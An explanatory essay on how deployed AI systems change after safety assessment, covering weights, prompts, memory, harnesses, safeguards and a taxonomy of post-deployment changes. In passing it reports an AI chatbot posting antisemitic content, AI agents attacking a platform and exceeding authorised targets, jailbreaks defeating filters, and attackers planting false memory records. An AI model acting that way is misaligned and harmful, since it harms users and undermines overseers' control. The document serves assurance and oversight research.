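# How AI systems change after deployment, and what a safety assessment then covers

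## What does it mean to assess a fixed AI model?

A safety assessment of an AI system examines whether the system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers run assessments before release, customers sometimes commission their own, and some laws require one before sale. The result usually identifies the system by model name and version number. But AI systems keep changing after testing. Developers train the model further, operators add documents and tools, and the surrounding software can carry notes from one conversation into the next. Whether an old assessment still applies after such a change depends on the assessed artifact, meaning the exact thing the evidence was about.

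A hypothetical shop puts an AI assistant on its website to handle refunds. In January the shop licenses a model, connects it to its order system and files the developer's safety report. In March the staff load a new returns policy and some old support tickets into the assistant's document store. In April they switch on a memory feature that carries notes on a customer's earlier complaints into later conversations. In May a contractor trains and attaches an adapter, a small set of added numbers that changes how the model responds. In June the settings page still shows the same model name. The assistant then gives one customer's address to another, and the shop takes out the safety report. The shop needs to know whether that report covers the model the developer trained, the assistant as it stood in January, or the service customers are using in June.

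### The parts of a deployed system

The model is the core of an AI system. Its weights are the learned numbers that, with the architecture, define its computation. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoder picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the computation runs again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, describes several other parts around the model: instructions, memory and retrieval, tools, guardrails, and an outside environment of databases, web pages and people. The harness is the software that manages the model's prompts, tools, memory and sequence of steps. The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes behaviour.

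A simplified version of Hydari and Iqbal's notation puts all this on one line:

> y ~ F(W, s, r, m, t, g, u)

Here y is the output, and "~" means that y is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same terms on the right can yield different outputs.

| Term | Part | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| W | Weights, including any attached adapter | The licensed model and the May adapter |
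| s | System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | "Be brief; never promise a delivery date" |
| r | Retrieved text, passages from a searchable store of documents (the retrieval index) | A paragraph of the returns policy |
| m | Persistent memory, stored records from earlier sessions | Notes on past complaints |
| t | Tools and the results they return | Order lookup, refund, handover to staff |
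| g | Safeguards: filters, classifiers and monitors | A filter that blocks card numbers |
| u | The user's input, with the conversation so far | The customer's message |

F covers the remaining parts, which are the harness, the decoder and the serving software that runs the model. These can change too. In the shop's case, r changed in March, m in April and W in May.

The term r is the text that reaches the model, which is a small part of the index. The harness searches the index using the customer's question and copies a few passages into the model's input, so a new document changes the output only for questions that retrieve it. An assistant with tools also runs in a loop, where the model's output becomes an action and the action's result joins the next input. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a one-token difference can therefore lead to a different lookup, a different result and a different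 decision about the customer's money.

The boundary between a model and a system is partly a legal matter. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, in the collection *AI Act Documents*, treats models as components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. The European Commission accordingly advises that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system. The distinction can matter in legal disputes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images. Regulators objected that the system violated privacy rights. Clearview replied that its algorithm and its database of facial data were separate components, which would make the algorithm a neutral tool. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada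 or Australia. The paper acknowledges that this was mostly due to differences in privacy law, but any operator could try the same argument about a retrieval index.

### Two kinds of assessment and the premise they share

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its usual parts as claims, arguments and evidence. The shop might claim that the assistant does not disclose one customer's data to another, and its evidence might be several hundred attempts by testers to make it do so. The argument is the rule for inferring the claim from those attempts, and it has to include a premise such as "customers use the same assistant that the testers attacked".

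A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before sale or use. In the AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils a particular list of requirements. The law fixes the list, whereas the author of a safety case chooses the claims. Either way, someone gathers evidence on one occasion and draws a conclusion about later ones. That step needs a premise with three parts:

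1. The thing in use is the thing that the assessors tested.
2. It behaves in use as it behaved under test.
3. Later changes are either absent, or the assessors examined them in advance.

In older engineering fields, it is often reasonable to assume that a system stays fixed after assessment. Lee and colleagues point out that safety cases in aerospace, rail and nuclear power rely on the same inputs producing the same outputs, and that aircraft software stays frozen after certification. The owner of an AI application may be unable to freeze anything. Lee and colleagues note that the model often belongs to another company, which may update it without notice, and that prompts, retrieved documents and tools shape behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess safety without considering them.

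Each part of the premise can fail while the other two hold. If the testers attacked the model without the shop's safeguards, they tested a different system from the one the shop deployed. If they tested the right system but wrote only in English, and half the customers write in Polish, the results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Even if neither problem existed in January, the May adapter can still introduce them.

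The words "examined them in advance" allow for systems that are meant to change. Under the AI Act, learning that the provider determined and assessed beforehand does not count as a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change serious enough to call for a new assessment. It is less certain how much change a provider can assess beforehand in practice. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider setting bounds beforehand on how far a given amount of fine-tuning (further training on new data) could shift a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that does this and doubt that one will arrive soon.

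### The same file and the same behaviour

The first part of the premise is easy to test, at least for W. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing even one bit of the file will, for all practical purposes, always produce a different string. If the assessors record the hash of the weights file and the operator's copy gives the same hash, the assessors and the operator have the same file. The operator can also hash the system prompt, the retrieval index and the adapter. A customer who uses the model over the internet has no file to hash, and has to trust the provider to keep the same weights under a dated version name.

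What a matching hash establishes is identity. Sameness of behaviour is a separate matter, and either can occur without the other.

Pacchiardi and colleagues list alterations that leave a model's behaviour substantially as it was: storing the weights in another format, moving to other chips that do not affect the output, and computing identical results by a faster method. The first changes the file's hash, but the model is the same in every sense that a safety assessor cares about.

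It is more worrying when a model's behaviour changes but its name stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of poor answers from its Claude models, whose names did not change, to three faults in its infrastructure. The first sent requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer input length. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The second gave high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. The third was a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. A hash of the weights would not have detected the second or third fault, because both were in the software that turns weights into text. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated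 mistakes.

In a later episode, the configuration was changed deliberately. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its coding product in March and April 2026. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, began clearing old reasoning from idle sessions (which a bug caused to repeat on every turn), and added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Users of the same named models complained that the product had become less intelligent or forgetful, while customers who called the models directly saw no change. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when staff removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes a safety failure, so they are evidence about quality and only indirectly about safety. Still,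 Anthropic needed weeks to find which term of the function had changed, even with full access to all of them, and the shop would find this much harder.

Pacchiardi and colleagues find "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. Similarly, a model could have every part modified and still behave exactly as before. They consider behaviour a relevant thing to compare and propose ways to measure the difference, but they think how much difference makes a new model is a decision for policy and law.

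The answer also depends on whether the question is about the model or the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that a chatbot's memory of its user does not adapt the model, because it only changes the model's input. They add in a footnote that it may count as adapting the system. In the terms used above, m has changed and W has not, so after April the shop has the same model and, arguably, a different assistant. Both descriptions are accurate, and if a safety report names only the model, the reader cannot tell which one it relies on.

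### Why "same input, same output" is a poor test

An assistant may answer the same test questions differently in January and June even if nobody has changed anything. This complicates the obvious way to check whether its behaviour has stayed the same, which is to repeat the questions and compare the answers.

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a refund assistant whose model scores four possible next steps, which are looking up the order (2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking a clarifying question (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0). The standard conversion raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A decoder that always takes the most probable option would look up the order every time. Many deployed systems instead sample, choosing each option at random according to its probability. With these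 probabilities, two runs of an unchanged assistant on an identical message will choose different steps slightly more than half the time.

An assessor should worry about the rare option, the denial. A tester who runs the message 100 times has about a one-in-seven chance of never seeing a denial, and needs roughly 155 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The probability also depends on the temperature, a decoder setting by which the system divides the raw scores before converting them to probabilities. With the same weights and the same message, the chance of a denial is about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.9% at 2.0.

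On ordinary servers, a fixed model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that an open model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

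The answers differed because computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. If two tokens are nearly tied, the number of other people using the service at that moment can determine which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

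How much this matters depends on how undecided the model is. *Beyond Reproducibility*, a study across several processors, batch sizes and models, finds negligible variation in token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant variation (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026)

 for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The refund assistant's two likeliest steps, at 0.637 and 0.202, both fall in that middle range. The effect can reach test scores as well: *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

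Exact repetition is still useful for diagnosis. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using fixed random seeds and recorded tool results because, with everything else held constant, an engineer can tell whether a new prompt or model version caused a difference. But a mismatch shows only that the output changed, not whether the change matters. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are different strings but the same answer for nearly any purpose, whereas a refund and a denial are different outcomes for the customer. A match on January's questions also doesn't show how the system would answer questions that weren't in the test.

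For systems whose behaviour varies, Hydari and Iqbal advise measuring the distribution: success rates, kinds of failure, and the spread across runs. The shop would then need to know how often the January assistant wrongly denied a refund over many runs, how much that rate varied when nothing had changed, and whether the June rate is outside that range.

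## What do today's assessments actually test?

The safety report that the shop filed in January would most likely be a system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. The card names a model, but its tests may have been run on a finished or unfinished version, with filters on or off, and in different harnesses.

### One set of weights, two products

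On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help a researcher or an attacker. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. In the notation above, they share W and differ in g. A hash of the weights file would be the same for both, even though the difference in g affects whether a stranger can get help with an attack.

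Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to find out what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to find out what the public will encounter. It says it will state in each section which one it used, so readers can tell which product each result applies to. However, it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another, and a vetted laboratory would want to know which description is correct.

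The system prompt also affects test results. When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its own chat site, the safety instructions in that site's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. The shop wrote its own system prompt, about brevity and delivery dates, so the better results are weak evidence about the shop's assistant.

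Sometimes a developer gives the test condition for only one side of a comparison. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model, includes a test that OpenAI built after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The test measures how often a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. This wording leaves unclear whether Astra's safeguards were also off. If they were on, the difference reflects the safeguards as well as the model.

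### Testing before the model is finished

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. Most results in the Fable and Mythos card come from the final snapshot. For some of the tests on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of a "helpful-only" variant, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to answer a virology question scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly, so testing the ordinary model could understate its capabilities.

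But the choice also means that most of the human experts who probed the model for weapons help worked with weights that no customer will use. Applying their findings to Fable 5.1 requires assuming that the finished model is no more capable in this field than the variant they tested. That is plausible, since training a model to refuse shouldn't add to its knowledge of virology, and Anthropic calls the snapshot representative. But Anthropic also reports that some of the weaknesses the experts found, such as overconfident plans and guessed figures, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant. Poor calibration is among the reasons Anthropic gives for placing the model below its threshold for help with novel weapons. If the finished model is better calibrated, the experts may have underestimated it. Anthropic did run its automated tests for that threshold on the final version, which reduces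 this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

A reader could easily miss all this, because Anthropic writes in the chapter's opening summary that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. It doesn't describe the earlier snapshot until two pages later.

Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. Anthropic gives them iterations of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and uses their findings in deciding whether to launch. The findings must therefore arrive before launch, when the developer may still be changing the model. As a result, an outside evaluator's report can name a released model even though the evaluator never tested the released weights.

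### What the harness adds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the details.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. As a game goes on, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort,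 which control how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, maximum for the first and high for the second. With effort held at maximum, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness still accounts for a gap of about 36 points. Across effort settings, scores range over 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly change in the other, so the effect of reasoning effort on Astra can't be stated without naming the harness.

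Press reports left out the harness when they compared the models' scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. Astra, the newer model, is still far ahead, but a good part of the advertised gap came from the harness. OpenAI had already reported the same effect for Sol in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction.

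ARC Prize treats both results as valid. One compares models through the same minimal interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. Safety assessors often need the second more urgently, because they use capability tests to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous. A score from the minimal interface is weak support for that argument if customers can get a much higher one by switching on two features.

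ARC-AGI-3 measures puzzle-solving, and dangerous abilities may depend less on the harness. The Fable and Mythos card gives a small example. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not think these differences are meaningful for weapons risk, and both models scored well above the human expert average of 0.221 on both versions. However, an assessor using a cut-off of 0.57 would have flagged Opus 5 under the old version and Mythos 5 under the new one.

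### Failures with the same weights

The three faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 each lasted more than a week. The misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests began on 5 August, and Anthropic finished correcting it on its own platform six weeks later, on 16 September. The setting that caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters was in place from 25 August to 2 September. The change that triggered the compiler bug went live in late August, and Anthropic reversed it for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

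About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the misrouting had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request was misrouted was likely to stay on the wrong server, while a colleague using the same model saw no problem. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An assessor who tested Sonnet 4 through Google would almost certainly have missed the problem.

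A daily check of the weights could not have detected the character and compiler faults. It would probably have missed the misrouting too, because the file on the proper servers was unchanged and some requests were going elsewhere. Anthropic's usual validation, which includes safety evaluations, also failed to catch the problem. The company's remedy was to run quality evaluations continuously on its live production systems, so that what it tests is much closer to what customers use.

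xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, failed far more visibly in July 2025. It posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025) gives the company's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot brought in a set of outdated instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

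xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduces them on his blog. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Earlier posts in a thread form part of Grok's input, so in a hateful thread the bot was under instruction to match the hate.

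xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that appears in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*. On that account, a weights check on the morning of 8 July would have shown nothing unusual. A hash of the full instructions, as the model received them, would have shown a change with the first reply after the update.

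xAI's account is the company's own, and outsiders cannot be sure that only the instructions changed that week. Engadget notes that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had promoted an update a few days earlier as "significantly" improving Grok's answers. Even if only the instructions changed, Grok's response to them depended on its weights. Another model given the same three lines might have produced rude answers but nothing worse. Testing Grok's weights under many different instructions might have exposed the weakness in advance.

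Safeguards can change just as fast. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, one safeguard was meant to limit the model's help with building frontier AI models. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it worked by methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, without telling the user. After an angry public reaction, Anthropic replaced it within 48 hours with a visible switch to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic then revised the system card, rewriting the description of the safeguard and deleting a footnote about models with the earlier version. A copy of the card saved on launch day therefore describes a safeguard that Anthropic has since replaced.

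Operators should keep updating their safeguards after an assessment, because attackers may learn to get past a filter that stays the same. Some changes to g and s are therefore needed to keep the assessment's conclusion true. In a plan from October 2024 that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) committed to rapidly retraining and retesting its filters as people discover new jailbreaks, meaning prompts that defeat a model's protections. If a patch was not yet ready, it would adjust the model's prompting.

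### Dated snapshots and moving names

When the shop's software sends a customer's message to the provider, it includes a model name, which the provider's servers use to select the weights that will process the message. Providers commonly offer two kinds of name. A dated name, such as "model-2026-01-15", refers to one snapshot, whose weights the provider promises not to change. A moving name, such as "model-latest", refers to whichever snapshot the provider currently prefers. If the shop uses a moving name, it can have different weights in June than in January without changing its own code. This happened to ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name and withdrew the update within days.

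An assessment that cites a moving name is hard to use later unless the reader knows where the name pointed on the day of the test. Dated names solve this for W, but anyone who uses them misses later improvements. They also don't fix the rest of the configuration, so a dated name for Sonnet 4 would not have protected anyone from Anthropic's misrouting. Even the weights that produce an answer can't always be identified from the name. When the filters on Fable 5 trip, for example, the reply comes from Opus 4.8.

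"Snapshot" can be confusing because it also refers to the copies that developers save during training. If an evaluator tested a copy from partway through training, the date in the released model's name identifies a different file.

### When developers assess a model again

Several developers have written policies on when to reassess their models, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Under it, Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release. It also publishes risk reports covering all its models together, regularly but not with every release. The August 2026 report assesses risk as of 15 July, so Anthropic had to explain in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos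 5.1 how the new model affected that assessment.

Anthropic must revisit its analysis between risk reports mainly when a new model is more capable. According to hugobowne's summary of version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the company must publish a discussion of the risks if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. It says the May revision "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". Anyone relying on this requirement therefore needs to check which version of the policy was in force.

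The February wording is about new models and doesn't mention memory, retrieval indexes or customers' own changes. None of the shop's changes would meet it, because the developer released nothing. The returns policy went into an index, the memory feature stored notes about customers, and the adapter came from a contractor. Anthropic's table of risk thresholds does consider altered weights, but as a form of attack. Under it, a developer should be able to argue that "unauthorized access to or modification of models" will not lead to catastrophe. The shop's contractor had permission, so the adapter would not fall under this threshold.

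The wording could also fail to cover a large rise in ability. At low effort, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 17.5% to 98.0% when ARC Prize changed the harness. A new model that improved this much on its predecessor would probably count as "significantly more capable". But Astra's weights were the same, so a rule that applies only to new models would not cover this change.

Some laws impose their own duties to update such reports. The voluntary policy would be of little use to the shop even if its trigger were broader, because it addresses catastrophes, not harms like a leaked home address. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and separate research. The shop would have to test for itself whether the assistant in its June form keeps one customer's details from another.

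## How can changes after deployment be classified?

Sorting changes by whether the weights have changed works badly in many cases. Under this rule, the shop would retest its assistant after the May adapter but not after the March documents or the April memory. The rule does have two advantages. A hash can show in seconds whether the weights have changed, and a change to the weights can affect any answer, whereas a new document affects only some.

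CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, describes several hypothetical cases. In one, a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants. Its staff use the vendor's settings page to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risk of unfair treatment, even though the code and training data stay the same. In another case, a hospital feeds the scores from a surgical-risk model into a ward alarm, which reacts sooner for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones. The risk model's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The alarm now receives scores unlike those its makers validated it on, so it may get worse at spotting patients in trouble although its own weights have not changed.

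The weights rule can also raise false alarms. In test-time training, the system updates some weights on the current input while it answers, then normally restores the originals. Under the rule, the shop would have a new model with every message, even though each change lasts only seconds. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of changing a trained model and labels this one "transient". It labels the document store behind a retrieval system "version-persistent", because the store stays in place until someone issues a new version. A change to the store can therefore last for years without altering any weights.

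The list also includes activation steering, which adjusts the numbers a model computes partway to an answer without changing its weights or the input text. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 used this kind of steering, among other methods.

### Four dimensions

Persistence is how long a change lasts: one answer, one session, until someone deletes it, or permanently. A permanent change doesn't expire and can't be deleted separately, so the provider would have to replace the weights to remove it. The main divide is between changes that end with the session and changes that don't. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) makes the same distinction. An assessor who starts every test in a fresh session with an empty memory will miss changes that build up across sessions. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep lasting records, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point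 out that designers can largely judge safety one task at a time if an agent resets after each task, but not if old records can influence new actions.

A change's scope is who it reaches: one user, one customer or all users. A customer here is a firm that buys the service, so the shop and all its shoppers count as one customer. A narrow change harms fewer people but is harder to find, because a test from another account won't show it. The actual scope can also differ from the intended one. Each memory note should have reached only the shopper it was about, but if the June leak came from the memory feature, a note about one shopper reached another.

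The controller is whoever decides that the change happens: the developer, the deploying firm, a user, a third party or the system itself. Often several share the decision. For example, the shop switched the memory on, but shoppers supply the words and the assistant chooses which to keep. The third party may be a contractor, as with the May adapter, or an attacker, whose change would not appear in a list of the shop's own decisions. Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can plant a false record during an ordinary conversation, and that the record may take effect long after the attacker has left.

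Changes can be classified by whether they can be reversed exactly, approximately or not at all. An exact rollback restores the earlier state bit for bit, and a hash can confirm it. An approximate rollback brings the behaviour back close to what it was.

The value depends on what one wants to remove. A provider that saved its old weights can restore the whole model exactly, but this also removes everything useful the model has learned since. Removing one bad lesson and keeping the rest is much harder. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to where the lesson is stored. In an external store, each record stays separate, so someone can correct it or keep dated versions of it. Training spreads a lesson across many weights, where it is hard to trace, expire or delete. The weights rule is therefore a good guide to how hard it is to remove a single lesson.

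### Checks and records

Suppose one developer retrains its model every month, and another lets its model learn continuously from live traffic. The two changes are nearly alike on the four dimensions. Both are permanent and reach all users, and either developer can go back to a saved copy. But someone can test the monthly version before its release, whereas the continuous updates reach users at once. A safety classification therefore needs a fifth dimension, whether anyone can check the change before it takes effect.

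When nobody can check each change, someone may still be able to check the limits on change. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines "bounded adaptation" as learning that is limited to a permitted set of updates and cannot rewrite those limits. The definition doesn't include a method for finding safe limits. This is a serious gap for weights, since Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for bounding the effect of fine-tuning in advance. Finding safe limits for a memory can be fairly easy. For example, the shop could have a filter reject any note that contains a street address, and test the filter.

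The sixth property is whether the change leaves a record. Test-time training and in-context learning, in which examples or instructions in the input change the behaviour, can both last for a single answer and affect a single user. If an answer shaped by in-context learning does harm, an investigator can read the conversation, provided the shop kept the log. After test-time training, the temporary weights that produced the answer are usually gone. Repeating the update on a saved input may recreate them, though the rounding differences that Thinking Machines Lab measured suggest the copy might not be exact.

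The shop also needs records of changes to tell whether old evidence still applies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), a preprint on when agents should keep their permissions, separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. A test of version 17 of a harness is still genuine and unexpired after the agent has evolved to version 18, but it may no longer apply if it relied on something that changed. If the change wasn't recorded, the shop can't tell whether its valid report still applies.

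### Seven forms of change

The table places seven common forms of change by these six properties. The rollback column is about the change itself and not its consequences.

| Form | Persistence | Scope | Controller | Rollback | Check before effect | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online weight updates (training continues on live data) | Permanent | Usually all users | The system, within the developer's settings | Exact for the whole model if a saved copy exists; approximate for one lesson | Of the limits; rarely of each update | Only if the developer keeps data and copies |
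| Periodic retraining | Permanent | All users of that version | Developer | Exact, if the old version still exists | Yes | Yes, a new version |
| Adapter swap | Until deleted | Usually one customer | Deploying firm or third party | Exact, by detaching it | Yes | Yes, if the firm logs the file and date |
| Index update | Until deleted | Usually one customer | Deploying firm; third parties if outside text flows in | Exact, if the firm keeps old versions | Yes, unless the feed is automatic | Yes, if the store keeps versions |
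| Persistent memory | Until deleted | One user, if separation holds | The system and the user | Exact for the note; approximate or none for copies | Possible | The note, but not always its origin |
| Test-time training | One answer or one session | Usually one user | The system | Exact, if the reset works | Of the method only | Usually none of the weights |
| In-context learning | One answer or one session | Usually one user | User, firm or third party | Exact, by starting afresh | Input filters only | The conversation, if logged |

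These are typical values, and a particular product may differ. A system prompt, for instance, also acts through the input, but the shop resends it with every message, so it reaches every shopper and lasts until someone deletes it. Afdideh and colleagues give the same caution about their own table and advise classifying what a deployment actually does. They also suggest documenting the persistence of the weights separately from that of the system around them.

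The table implies that a memory can outlast a weight update. Test-time training is the extreme case of a short-lived update, but even a "permanent" change to the weights ends when the provider releases a new version. The shop keeps the assistant's notes in its own storage and can give them to the new model on its first day. A false note from April would then affect a model that didn't exist when the assistant wrote the note. Ding and colleagues observe that even a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence if the retrieval system ranks the summary higher.

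### Why deletion is not the same as undoing

Suppose a note wrongly allows a shopper refunds without a receipt, and staff later find and delete it. According to the table, this is an exact rollback because the record is gone. But the assistant may already have paid refunds because of the note, and deleting it does not recover the money. The note may also have been included in a weekly summary of "how we handle refunds", which the assistant still reads.

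Ding and colleagues call deletion "a retrieval edit, not an erasure" because material derived from a record can survive elsewhere after the system stops finding the record itself. They call rollback the rarest capability. The 435 works they surveyed focus more on storing and retrieving records than on governing them or recovering from bad ones, though they present the collection as a map of the field, not a full count. Reversing a record properly would require links to its copies and to the actions it led to, so that staff could find them and repair what they can.

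How much staff can repair also depends on the action the system took. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that click through a screen with agents that issue commands directly. A command is often easier to audit afterwards, but it usually has more power over files and networks than a click. If an assistant with a refund tool and an assistant that only drafts replies held the same false note, the first would do far more damage.

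Some actions are still pending when a note is deleted. Shajari describes a trading agent whose approved order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, but a worker that relies on the old approval submits the order anyway. Shajari proposes numbering each state of the agent's authority, recording the current number on every approval, and rejecting any approval with an old number. A prototype did this for orders sent to a simulated broker. The shop could do something similar with refunds that go out overnight, but only if deleting a note also changed the number.

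A change can also move from one row of the table to another, which *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls migration. A note from one conversation becomes more persistent when the system moves it to long-term memory. A memory gains the power to act when the system turns it into a skill (a stored procedure that the agent can run), and a local observation gains a new audience when the system copies it into a shared file. The survey counts such a move as a change even if the text stays the same. For example, a shop that compared only the wording of its records would miss the change if "this shopper got a refund without a receipt" went from being a fact about one case to a precedent for all cases.

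### Other classifications

CERRE, a think tank, proposes that official guidance on the EU AI Act sort changes into four layers. The model layer includes fine-tuning and changes of architecture. The system layer includes tools, data sources and system prompts. The safeguards layer covers filters and safety thresholds, and the organisational layer covers human oversight and the division of responsibility between provider and deployer. The proposal has no legal force, and it is part of a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others.

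The layers cover changes that the seven forms omit. If the shop stopped requiring staff to approve refunds above £200, the risk would rise even though every term in Hydari and Iqbal's function could stay the same. But the layers are less useful for distinguishing changes within a layer. The returns policy and the memory notes both belong to the system layer, but staff chose the policy and can read it before it goes live, whereas the assistant writes the notes by itself.

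Shajari's category of "adaptive state" covers whatever can change an agent's future actions as a result of experience: weights, adapters, prompts that the agent controls, persistent memory, learned skills, routing rules, generated code and the configuration of the harness. It excludes the agent's permissions, the policies that govern it and the records of its assessment, because the agent must not be able to edit them. This division suits an assistant that modifies itself, but it is less useful for the returns policy, which staff loaded by hand. That policy belongs in Shajari's wider description of the system and its dependencies.

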